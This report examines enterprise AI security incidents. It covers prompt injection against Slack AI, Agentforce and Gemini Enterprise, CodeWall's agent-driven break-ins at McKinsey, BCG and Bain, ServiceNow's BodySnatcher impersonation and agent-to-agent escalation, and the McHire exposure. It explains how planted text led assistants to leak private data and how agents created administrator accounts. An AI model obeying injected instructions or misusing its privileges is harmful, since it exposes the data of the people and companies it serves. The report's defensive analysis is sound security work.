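This let the attacker do more than the Slack flaw had. In PromptArmor's Slack demonstration, the victim had to ask for the secret before it could leak. In Gemini Enterprise, the planted text would make the assistant look for the secret even when the user asked about something harmless. Getting the data out also seems to have been easier. Researchers attacking Copilot and Agentforce had to get past a list of approved servers, but the published accounts of GeminiJack mention no such obstacle.

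Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma as saying that each organisation chooses in advance which data sources to connect, and Gemini Enterprise can then use those sources for every user's queries. The magazine describes the data searched as "authorized", so the employee's own permissions presumably still applied within those sources. A company that connected every source during setup would have had the most data at risk.

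Noma reported the flaw to Google in May 2025, according to SecurityWeek, or in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google confirmed receipt in August, and the work was complete by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma had described the findings accurately and that Google had mitigated the vulnerability.

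Google changed how Gemini Enterprise interacts with its retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the platform from Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools, which had the same weakness. Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-driven process. Noma wrote in its post that the fix dealt with the core problem, the confusion of instructions with content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know which changes it had made. Noma's assurance is therefore hard to rely on. An outside team can confirm that its own attack no longer works, but not how the model would treat a different instruction.

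Google Cloud now also uses a policy engine in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the university, designed the method with Lillian Tsai. Before each tool call runs, the method compares the call an agent proposes with the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules. In principle, such a check could detect that a question about budgets had led to a search for salaries.

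### What the three products had in common

The table sets out the main differences.

| Platform | Entry point | Data within reach | Exit channel | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A message in a public channel | Messages in the victim's private channels | A link the victim had to click | A patch that Slack has not described |
| Agentforce | A form on a public website | Customer and sales records | An image from an expired but trusted domain | Salesforce secured the domain and limited output to approved addresses |
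| Gemini Enterprise | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Emails, calendar entries and documents in connected sources | An image from the attacker's server | Google changed retrieval and separated Vertex AI Search, without giving details |

Every entry point in the table was working as intended. Companies have public channels so that colleagues can find each other's messages, and they put forms on their websites so that strangers can write to them. Levi told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that an attacker sometimes needs only "influence over something your trusted agent will consume". That influence was hardest to get in Slack, at least before the change on 14 August, because the attacker needed an account in the workspace, whereas a stranger could get it in Agentforce or Gemini Enterprise.

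Copilot shares the rest of this common design. Each platform put the attacker's text in the same context as private data, the model followed the instructions in it, and the chat window turned the output into a working link or image. Vendors could most easily remove the working links and images, since the assistant would be less convenient without them but still useful.

The expired domain was a mistake specific to Salesforce. Language models do not cause companies to lose control of domains they trust, and a routine check of the list of trusted domains would have found the problem. Slack AI's missing citations were also a product fault, although they hid the attack rather than making it possible.

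Some of the other differences came from design decisions. Slack chose to search public channels that the user had not joined. This helps people find information, but it also let an attacker use a channel nobody else visited. Google ran two products on closely linked retrieval systems, so one weakness affected both. These choices were reasonable while retrieved text seemed harmless, but became risky once the model could follow instructions in it.

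Vendors continued to have similar problems in 2026. In *GitLost*, Levi described a flaw in the AI agents that GitHub, a Microsoft company, offers for automating software work. An outsider could use publicly posted text to obtain data from an organisation's private code repositories. In *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Mascellino (2026) reported that a single link could trigger a leak of company data through the Rovo assistant. Atlassian, which makes project management software, fixed the flaw.

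### Is it all one flaw?

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within ten days. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that all four depended on the same flaw. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo had similarly told SC Media that GeminiJack was "not just a vendor specific bug" and that models generally treat untrusted content as instructions.

The Slack, Salesforce and Google cases support this view about the cause. None of the attacks would have worked if the models had reliably ignored instructions in retrieved text, whatever the state of the domains, citations and connected sources. Different teams developed the products for different purposes, so a shared coding error is an unlikely explanation.

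The fixes fit the idea of a single shared flaw less well. If the products had one flaw in the sense that engineers usually mean, a fix for one should also work for the others. Securing Salesforce's expired domain would not have protected users of Slack or Gemini Enterprise, and separating Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise has no equivalent in Slack. A strict list of approved addresses is the most transferable of the published fixes, and it would probably have blocked the Slack link and the Gemini image too, but both assistants would have been just as likely to follow injected instructions.

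Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "flaw" for both the common cause and the particular faults. Customers deciding whether to connect an assistant to confidential files need to know the common cause, because it will probably still be there after the next patch. Developers repairing the product need to know the particular faults, which they can fix this week. Calling everything one flaw can make a fixable fault, such as an expired domain, seem unavoidable, while listing only separate bugs can mislead customers into thinking the assistant will be safe once the vendor has fixed them all.

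The cases also give little evidence of how common the weakness is. Noma found two of the three, as well as the GitHub flaw, and a team that has succeeded with one method will naturally try it on other products. PromptArmor and Noma both sell services that customers are more likely to buy when they worry about AI agents, and they probably would not have published a blog post about an assistant that resisted their attempts. The cases do show that the weakness appeared in important products from several large vendors, and Google's confirmation makes them difficult to dismiss as marketing.

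It also matters which part a vendor repairs, because a model that follows injected instructions can do harm without sending any data out. In PromptArmor's phishing demonstration, the false link could lead the victim to give away a secret, so the assistant did not need to reveal one. Noma warned that attackers might also use the Agentforce weakness to change customer records, although its demonstration only read them. Restricting links and images to approved addresses would not prevent such changes, because the altered records stay inside the company's own database. The platform would have to check the agent's actions before they are carried out, or give the agent no permission to change records.

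## How did an outside tester get into the consulting firms' AI platforms?

In February and March 2026, a London start-up called CodeWall got into systems at the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain by exploiting ordinary faults, such as interfaces with no login and a password left in a website's public code. It did not deceive a model, unlike the researchers in the cases described so far, who reached private data by planting instructions for a model to follow.

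CodeWall found the security flaws with an AI agent that searches for and tests them by itself. The company sells this kind of testing, and its blog posts are the main source for all three cases. The consulting firms fixed the flaws quickly, but their descriptions of the exposure differ from CodeWall's.

### Lilli: 22 interfaces without a login

Lilli is McKinsey's internal chatbot platform, which the firm launched in 2023. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use it and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. They use it to discuss client work, analyse documents and search decades of McKinsey's research.

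The chat page an employee sees relies on interfaces, which are addresses where one program sends requests to another, such as a request to save a search. CodeWall's agent found McKinsey's documentation for more than 200 of these interfaces on the open internet. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those allowed SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a command hidden in a visitor's input.

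McKinsey's developers had used parameterised queries, the standard protection, for the values in each request but not for the labels that identify those values. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian explains that most testing tools focus on values, so many assessments could miss this kind of flaw. CodeWall ran a widely used free scanner against Lilli, and the scanner found nothing. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

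The agent also found an access-control flaw. By combining it with the database flaw, the agent could read individual employees' search histories, which showed what they were working on.

Price said the intrusion took two hours and cost $20 in model usage. Kiledjian doubts it was that fast, because getting data out through a flaw like this is usually slow and he thinks CodeWall gave too little technical detail to show that its agent had full control of the database so soon. The speed matters much less to McKinsey than to CodeWall's sales pitch, since a real intruder could have taken weeks.

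CodeWall says it made the discovery on 28 February 2026 and emailed McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of information security replied asking for detailed evidence. The same day, the firm closed the open interfaces, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, and McKinsey posted a short statement two days later.

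Kiledjian thinks nine days is too short to finish a forensic review and rule out earlier intruders. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post and agreed to the date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the figures in the post, which makes it less likely that they were grossly invented. But a company may leave a figure unchallenged because it doesn't want to discuss it, and Price is the only source for this account.

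### How much of McKinsey's data was exposed?

CodeWall says its agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also lists 95 model configurations, including system prompts, and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. The messages were in plain text, so anyone who got into the database could have read them.

These figures describe the data the agent could reach, not how much it accessed or took. To show that data was reachable, a tester has to demonstrate a missing check and identify the data it left exposed. Showing what the tester read requires records of the queries and answers. Showing that data was taken requires copies in the tester's possession or records of what left the network.

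The agent could have counted 46.5 million messages without reading any of them, because a database can return the number of records it holds without displaying them. Kiledjian notes that CodeWall does not say whether its totals are records the agent retrieved or counts from the database's description of its contents. The agent almost certainly read only a small fraction of the messages, since reading them all in the day between the discovery and the email to McKinsey would have meant reading about 540 a second.

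CodeWall says its agent received live data, starting with a real employee's identifier, and read search histories. The company calls the testing "verification-only" and says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, determine the impact and document the evidence. But a tester could justify a good deal of reading as a way to determine impact. CodeWall advertises the Lilli case in its list of research posts with the line "What it extracted was worse than we expected." The word "extracted" suggests that data left McKinsey's system, though it may just be loose advertising copy. CodeWall has published no McKinsey records, and McKinsey has not accused it of keeping any.

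McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the vulnerability existed and was fixed quickly. The firm writes that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. The statement does not mention employees' messages, their search histories or the system prompts, and it neither accepts nor rejects CodeWall's figures.

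Both accounts could be true, as Kiledjian also observes, because CodeWall writes mainly about what its agent could have read, whereas McKinsey writes only about whether its investigators found that anyone had read client information. The accounts are still in some tension, because employees discuss client work on Lilli, and an agent that had read many conversations would probably have come across client information. McKinsey's finding fits better with the agent having read only a small sample of them. How much weight that finding deserves depends on how completely the firm's logs recorded database queries, which McKinsey has not published.

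The two sides disagree more directly about the files. CodeWall says the database held the files' names and addresses for downloading them. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). According to the article, CodeWall said the agent had automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problem. If that is right, CodeWall may not have tested whether the download addresses worked. The file names alone could still do damage, because the title of a slide deck may reveal which company a client wants to buy.

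The table shows how well the public evidence supports the main claims.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lilli had a vulnerability, and McKinsey fixed it within hours | Confirmed | McKinsey says so |
| 22 interfaces required no login, and one allowed SQL injection | Credible, but not confirmed in detail | Kiledjian finds CodeWall's description technically sound |
| An outsider could read 46.5 million messages | Unsupported so far | CodeWall gives a total but no proof, and McKinsey has not commented on it |
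| An outsider could download 728,000 files | Disputed | A person close to McKinsey denies it |
| The agent could change the database as well as read it | Unsupported so far | CodeWall reports no test change, and McKinsey has not commented |
| Nobody accessed client data | Not established | McKinsey found no evidence of access, which is a weaker claim |

Some later accounts blurred these differences. The consulting firm Milliman wrote that the agent had succeeded in "pulling out" the 46.5 million messages and the "credentials" of 57,000 users. CodeWall had claimed access to accounts, not passwords, and had not claimed to have copied all the messages. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), errs in McKinsey's favour by stating that "no client data was compromised". The AI Incident Database's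 *Incident 1412* is more careful, describing the exposure as alleged and repeating McKinsey's wording about evidence.

### Why it matters that an intruder could rewrite the system prompts

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as its messages, and CodeWall says the flaw allowed its agent to write to that database. If so, an intruder could have changed the instructions the model received with every employee's question, which is a more unusual risk than the exposure of messages.

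Suppose an operator writes a system prompt instructing the model to compare suppliers on price and quality, and an intruder adds a preference for one packaging firm. When a consultant asks which firm a biscuit maker should use, the assistant recommends the intruder's choice in its usual confident tone, and it does the same for the consultant's colleagues. The model is working correctly because it is following its system prompt, but the operator does not know that the prompt has changed.

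A model may recognise that an instruction in an email has no authority, but here an intruder's text would arrive as the system prompt, which developers train models to obey. This involves no prompt injection, so better resistance to injection would not help. It might even make matters worse if it came from training the model to follow its system prompt more strictly. The security vendor Promptfoo says an intruder could also edit the retrieval information elsewhere in the database to change which documents the assistant found, again without tricking the model.

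The attacks on Copilot and Gemini Enterprise worked through one victim's session and permissions, but a change to Lilli's system prompts could have affected everyone who used the assistant, including people who never opened a suspicious document.

According to CodeWall, an intruder could distort financial models or strategic advice, which consultants would tend to trust because it came from their own firm's tool. It says the intruder could also remove the assistant's instructions on what to refuse, or have the assistant put confidential information into its answers in the hope that someone would copy it into a client document. This last method works only if the consultant doesn't notice the information, so it seems a less dependable way to steal data than reading the database. The distorted advice is the greater worry, because a company can search for stolen files but may never find out which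 recommendations an altered prompt influenced.

DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) explains why companies may be unprepared for tampering with their system prompts. They have notification rules, response plans and insurance for stolen data, but they usually treat system prompts as ordinary settings, with few dedicated access controls and little monitoring for changes.

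CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute. A company could detect the change if it logs changes to its database, or if it keeps earlier versions of its prompts and compares them. It is not known whether McKinsey did either. CodeWall writes that the flaw was not "read-only", but does not report changing a prompt to prove it. Changing one on a live system would have been reckless, so the lack of a demonstration is to CodeWall's credit, but readers have only CodeWall's word that the flaw allowed changes.

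Later accounts also inflated the number of prompts. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model and said they included system prompts. DHInsights and a security director quoted by The Stack reported this as 95 writable system prompts. The exact number matters little in practice, because changing one widely used prompt would affect a great many answers.

Kiledjian recommends protecting prompts as closely as a company's most valuable data, with version control and monitoring. He regards the break-in as a conventional failure of application security rather than a new class of AI attack, though the AI platform changed what an intruder could do afterwards. This distinction seems right. A developer who had never heard of prompt injection could have closed the open interface, but would have needed to know what a system prompt does to understand how much depended on closing it.

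McKinsey closed the known way in but did not say in its statement whether it had moved the prompts out of the shared database or added checks on changes to them.

### BCG: a data warehouse open to queries

CodeWall turned to BCG three days after publishing the McKinsey post. It entered a data warehouse, a large database that a company uses for analysis, rather than a chatbot. The warehouse belonged to a portal for BCG's analytics and AI tools.

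BCG's documentation was public, as McKinsey's had been. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the documentation described 372 interfaces, most of which required a login. One that did not would run any database query it received. The interface was built to run queries, apparently for BCG's own analysts, so the flaw was a missing login check rather than SQL injection. CodeWall says the account behind the interface could also change the data, so an intruder might have altered figures that BCG's consultants used in their advice.

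CodeWall counted 3.17 trillion rows in the warehouse, or 131 terabytes. Much of this was labour-market data that BCG had licensed from outside suppliers, including job histories, skills and pay. CodeWall also lists purchase receipts and companies' spending on cloud computing. It says BCG's own records included employees' names and login times, and a list matching 399 specialists to the client cases they worked on.

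The number of rows is a poor guide to the number of people affected. One set contains 8.7 billion records of employees joining and leaving companies, more than the world's population, because it includes monthly snapshots going back years. The list of 399 matched specialists is far smaller, but it may have been more sensitive for BCG's clients than billions of pay benchmarks.

CodeWall notified BCG on 12 March, the day it found the problem. BCG asked for details on 14 March, received the evidence and fixed the flaw that day. CodeWall published on 31 March after sharing several drafts with the firm. It says it incorporated BCG's feedback and that BCG declined to comment for the post.

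According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, a summary of a Financial Times report, BCG confirmed that it fixed the issue within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. The summary is a weak source for the exact wording because it contains obvious errors, including a disclosure date in 2023.

If that was BCG's position, it conflicts with CodeWall's account on two points. CodeWall describes the data as commercially licensed, but "public" and "licensed" may both be accurate, because a supplier can license a collection it compiled from public sources. "Anonymised" is harder to reconcile with a list of named BCG employees, though BCG may have meant the labour-market data and not its own access records. Neither side has published enough to settle the question.

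The outside suppliers also make it harder to tell whether the tester had permission, because BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* exclude third parties' data from the programme.

### Bain: a password in the public code

Bain's platform, Pyxis, is closer to Lilli and includes an AI chatbot. Consumer companies use it to study purchases and compare themselves with competitors. When someone visits the Pyxis website, their browser downloads the code that runs the page. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that this code contained a working username and password, which the company's agent found and used within 18 minutes.

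Bain's platform required a login, but any visitor to the website could read the password for a working account. Developers should keep such passwords on the company's own servers, where visitors cannot read them. CodeWall suspects that someone added the account during development and that nobody removed it before the site went live.

The information visible in the account was not very sensitive. The agent then found another SQL injection flaw in the database behind the page. The account had far more permissions than it needed, with read and write access across 11 databases. Narrower permissions would have limited what a stranger could do with the exposed password.

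CodeWall reports finding 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, with codes in place of customers' names. It also found 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including some by employees of Bain's clients. Several of these employees asked about other companies' sales or lost customers, and one question was about a company's share of the pizza and Italian food category. Such questions could show a rival what a competitor is worried about, even without the answers.

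In this case, CodeWall read at least some of the conversations and kept some of their text, since it published several of the questions with the company names blacked out. It does not say how many of the 9,989 conversations it opened. It also published a screenshot of the Pyxis dashboard, which supports its claim to have logged in.

The agent also found 36,869 login tokens in an activity log, each next to the email address of the employee it belonged to. A token is a string of characters that proves a user has already signed in, so anyone with a valid one can act as that user without a password. These tokens lasted a year. CodeWall says an intruder could also have created new accounts, which would have kept working after Bain replaced the exposed password. After a breach like this, a company therefore has to cancel tokens and look for unfamiliar accounts as well as change the password.

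Pyxis's 18,621-character system prompt was also readable, and it described Bain's report methods and the structure of its databases. CodeWall does not claim that anyone could rewrite the prompt, so the concern here is the loss of trade secrets rather than altered advice, which was possible with Lilli.

According to CodeWall's timeline, the agent began examining Bain's systems on 12 March and quickly found serious flaws, but CodeWall did not email the firm until 17 March. CodeWall gives no reason for the delay, although it had notified BCG on the day of discovery. Bain replaced the password on 18 March and finished the repairs the next day. CodeWall published on 13 April.

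Bain said it investigated immediately, brought in outside security specialists and added protections, according to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, which also draws on the Financial Times. The firm disputed CodeWall's description of the platform and of the scale of the problem. According to Rankiteo, Bain also said that Pyxis is separate from its core client systems and does not store proprietary data.

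That explanation may well be right about the transactions, which came from an outside supplier. It fits the conversations less well, since clients' employees wrote the questions. CodeWall also says the databases included material that Bain had built for particular clients. Bain could be using "proprietary" in a narrower sense, but the published summaries of its reply do not define the term. Bain's general objection to CodeWall's account of the scale is also hard to assess because it includes no alternative figures.

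### What CodeWall had to gain

At the time of the McKinsey case, Price told the Financial Times that he was CodeWall's only employee. All three posts end by inviting companies to become early customers. The company formally launched in October 2026 with $4 million in funding. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the break-ins at the three consulting firms as a demonstration of CodeWall's product. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* had already called the Lilli case a calling card.

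A company in that position benefits from reporting large totals and dramatic timings, which are the parts of its account with the least public evidence. It has much less reason to invent a flaw, because the targeted firm could deny it. None of the three firms denied having a flaw, and all of them made repairs.

In the Bain post, CodeWall concludes from its "three for three" record that other organisations are probably vulnerable too. That record cannot show how common serious flaws are, because CodeWall chose similar firms that were building similar products, and it does not say in its posts how many other targets the agent examined without success. The three cases do show that wealthy firms with good reputations can still lack basic security.

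CodeWall also argues that its agent succeeded where ordinary security tests failed, but its evidence is uneven. It says the firms "almost certainly" run regular tests, but it is guessing about what those tests covered. It admits that any scanner could have spotted Bain's password, so that case is better evidence of a missed routine check than of an AI agent's special ability. The Lilli flaw is stronger evidence for the agent, because a conventional scanner examined the same system and found nothing.

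## What goes wrong when a platform does not check who is asking?

Authentication checks who is asking, and authorisation checks what that person may read or do. The open interfaces behind McKinsey's Lilli required no authentication. Other platforms have had inadequate checks.

Both checks are fairly simple when Anna signs in to her company's expenses system herself. The system checks her password and shows her own claims. If she asks a chatbot in Slack about her claims instead, the expenses system receives the request from the chatbot, which it can authenticate without identifying who typed the question.

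The company could give the chatbot its own account, which would need access to everyone's claims because anyone might ask. Only the chatbot's behaviour would then keep Anna from seeing a colleague's claims. Alternatively, the chatbot could send the expenses system proof that it is acting for Anna, and the system could apply her permissions. This is safer if the proof is reliable.

Authorisation is also harder for an agent than for ordinary software. Administrators try to give each program only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can do this for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when a company deploys it. They also ask how a platform should decide whether a user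 may see an answer that combines several sources. For instance, an employee may be allowed to see meeting-room bookings and flight bookings, but an agent that combines them might tell her which competitor the directors are negotiating with.

### The confused deputy

A program that works for many people can easily become a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's optional output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,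 and the output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for which task. Hardy writes that it "serves two masters". Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and someone would have had to update the check whenever another sensitive file was added. Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a key to the customer's own output file. Since the customer had no key to the billing file, the compiler could not have overwritten it on the customer's behalf.

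An agent can repeat the compiler's mistake without any hidden text. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies published guidance that describes an agent with broad access to company computers so that it can install updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, and nothing checks whether the employee has it too, so the agent carries out both requests and erases logs that might have shown what the employee was doing.

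### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Employees can use its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to reset a password or order equipment. A company can connect the chatbot to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that staff do not have to log in to ServiceNow separately. Virtual Agent originally followed only fixed workflows. ServiceNow later extended the same connection to its Now Assist AI agents, which plan their own steps for carrying out a request.

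Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, found two faults in that extension and called the resulting attack BodySnatcher. Outside programs had to present a secret, in effect a password, to connect. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who obtained it could contact the chatbot of any company where the connection was active. The platform then matched the sender to an employee's account by email address alone. An outsider with the secret and an employee's email address could therefore act as that employee without the employee's password or phone.

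Someone who gives an email address is only claiming to be its owner, and plenty of strangers know the address. The secret could at best have shown that a message came from an approved program, and it could hardly show even that once every customer had the same one.

Costello considers the risk from these two faults alone relatively minimal. An impersonator could have sent IT support a request in an administrator's name, and a helpful technician might have granted it, but any reply went to an address the attacker did not control. The AI agents made the impersonation far more useful, because ServiceNow supplied customers with sample agents, one of which could create records in any database table, including the tables for user accounts and their roles. Costello demonstrated this by impersonating an administrator, having the agent create a new administrator account, and logging in to it.

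The agent asked whoever was in the conversation to confirm each change before making it, but that was the attacker, who could approve the change without seeing the question. Costello also found that any active agent could run if the user had the right permissions, although customers had generally believed that an agent could run only after they had made it available in a chat channel. A company might therefore have been at risk from a sample agent that none of its staff had ever used.

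AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the secret and removing the sample agent, and emailed its customers the same day. According to The Stack, the company posted its short advisory only on a customer portal. The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026, when MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) appeared with a CVSS score of 9.3. ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts, but companies that run the software themselves had to install the fix.

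ServiceNow said it knew of no exploitation, according to *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (Willing, 2026). The US cyber security agency CISA also recorded none in the MITRE entry, though it made that assessment only two days after publication.

Willing points out that the attack required no clever prompt injection. The agent followed instructions that appeared to come from an administrator, as it should have. A model with perfect resistance to injected text would still have created the account, because the platform had already identified the attacker as an administrator.

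ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category for software that runs with more permissions than it needs. That category fits the sample agent better than the email check. The faulty check let the outsider in, while the agent's permissions determined how much damage the outsider could do.

### One agent enlists another

In November 2025, before the details of BodySnatcher were public, AppOmni described a different problem with ServiceNow's agents, which arose even though the platform had correctly identified its users.

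Now Assist agents can pass work to each other. If an agent lacks the tools for a task, the platform looks for another agent on the same team that has them. By default, agents that a company publishes in the same place join one team and can find each other, often without the company's staff realising it.

Costello set up a user with very few rights, who could not read other people's support tickets. The user planted text in a record that an agent later processed for an administrator. That agent called on a more powerful one, and confidential text ended up where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The possible damage depended on which tools the team of agents had, and in other tests it included changes to users' privileges.

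The administrator was allowed to read the confidential text, and the agents ran with the administrator's permissions, but the instruction came from someone who was not allowed to read it. The attacker already had an account on the system, so the attack did not need a way to send the data outside.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello agreed that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior," and he found that alarming (The Hacker News, 2025).

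The access rules barred this user from reading that ticket, but the user read it, which presumably nobody intended. ServiceNow has a point, because the agents did what their settings allowed and customers can change those settings. Slack had defended its search of public channels in much the same way. But explaining the feature in the documentation helps only customers who read it and then change the defaults.

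AppOmni recommends that a person approve any action that changes records or sends email. It also advises companies to put agents in small teams, each limited to one kind of task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that edits accounts. According to AppOmni, these attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without approval. Approval could work here, although it failed against BodySnatcher, because the request would go to the real administrator, who might question why sorting a ticket required copying another one. Administrators may be less likely to question such requests if they see dozens a day.

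AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, since it announced a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents that same month (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow has confirmed that the agents behave this way, so customers do not have to rely on AppOmni's account.

A stricter remedy is to lower a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes. David C recommends this rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent reading the planted text would have had only the low-privileged user's rights and could not have opened the confidential ticket for anyone. The rule is appealingly simple but limiting in practice, because an assistant that reads email from strangers would have only a stranger's privileges and could do very little with what it had read.

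### McHire: a forgotten account and numbered records

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. The bot, made by Paradox.ai, collects contact details and preferred shifts and gives applicants a personality test. In mid-2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined it after reading complaints that it was giving nonsensical answers.

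Carroll and Curry applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, the chatbot. This failed, apparently because the bot could give only prepared replies. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account of the case on ian.sh, then describes a login page with an option for Paradox's own staff. A test account there still had an easily guessed default password, identical to the username. They used it to log in as administrators of a fictitious restaurant.

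So far they had found nothing confidential, since the restaurant's employees all worked for Paradox. The more serious fault was that an interface on the site returned the record for any application number it received, without checking whether the account was authorised to see it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls this access-control flaw an insecure direct object reference. The numbers ran in sequence, so someone with an account for an imaginary restaurant could view applications to any real one. A record contained the applicant's name, email address and phone number, along with a token for logging in as that applicant.

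ian.sh gives the number of applicants whose data was reachable as more than 64 million. The figure seems to come from the researchers' own test application, whose number was slightly above 64 million. It is therefore a count of records, and some people will have applied more than once.

Paradox replied in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records did not belong to an identified candidate and contained no personal information. If that is right, fewer than 32 million records contained personal information, but Paradox gave no figure. The company also said that the researchers had opened seven records and had "viewed and downloaded" the five that contained personal details.

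Tens of millions of records may have been reachable, but testers accessed seven. Headlines such as Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* give only the larger number, which is a fair measure of how bad the missing check was but not of how many people's details were taken. Paradox said its records showed that nobody except the researchers had used the test account.

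Carroll and Curry could not find a public contact for reporting security problems, so they emailed people at random. They reached McDonald's and Paradox on 30 June 2025, and the password stopped working less than two hours later. Paradox confirmed the next evening that the problem was fully fixed, and later promised a security contact and a bug bounty.

The test account had been idle since 2019. Paradox admits that its penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, missed the problem. The company announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two well-known security standards. It told Krebs on Security (2025) that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at the time, and that this had since changed.

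Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox developer's personal device in June 2025, including the login for the company's single sign-on system, which lets staff use many services with one account. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a second proof of identity since 2020. But the malware had also copied login cookies, small files that keep a user signed in, and some were not due to expire until December. Depending on how a company has set up its systems, a thief with such a cookie may be able to skip the login checks.

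### What would have prevented these cases?

Most of the missing controls were already standard practice before chatbots could do anything more than chat.

| Case | What the platform accepted | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher | A secret common to all customers, and an email address | A second proof of identity before linking an outside user to an account |
| ServiceNow's cooperating agents | One user's instruction, with another user's permissions | Approval of sensitive actions by the real user, or separate teams for powerful agents |
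| McHire's test account | A default password | Deleting unused accounts and rejecting default passwords |
| McHire's applications | Any record number from any logged-in user | A check that the account may open that particular record |

Giving each customer a different secret would have limited BodySnatcher to companies whose secret had leaked, but a thief could still have impersonated those companies' staff. AppOmni therefore emphasizes the second proof of identity more. It warns that choosing this option in ServiceNow's settings is not enough, because the code that links the accounts must also perform the check. Requiring single sign-on for ordinary logins would not have helped, because an attacker who controlled such a powerful agent could have used it to bypass that requirement.

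AppOmni concludes that AI agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws." BodySnatcher supports this, because the same impersonation was of little use until it reached an agent that could create accounts. But an ordinary program would have been about as dangerous if it could write to any table and accepted commands from anyone with an administrator's email address, so the language model was not the source of the danger. Agents make this combination more likely because companies want them to handle unplanned requests and are therefore tempted to give them broad permissions. Agents also accept requests in plain language, so an intruder does not need to find an existing function that does the intended harm.

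McHire shows that a company cannot assume a simple chatbot is safe. Its bot could do almost nothing, and the researchers' attempt to manipulate it failed, yet the flaw gave access to millions of people's details, which the bot had collected in one place. A more capable agent would have added to the danger.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against several of these failures, including secrets that never change or that several agents share, and permissions that are checked only when an agent starts up rather than for each action. They also warn that an intruder acting through a trusted agent leaves logs that look legitimate. In BodySnatcher, for example, the platform treated the intruder's actions as the administrator's own. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out many products that companies have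 already bought.

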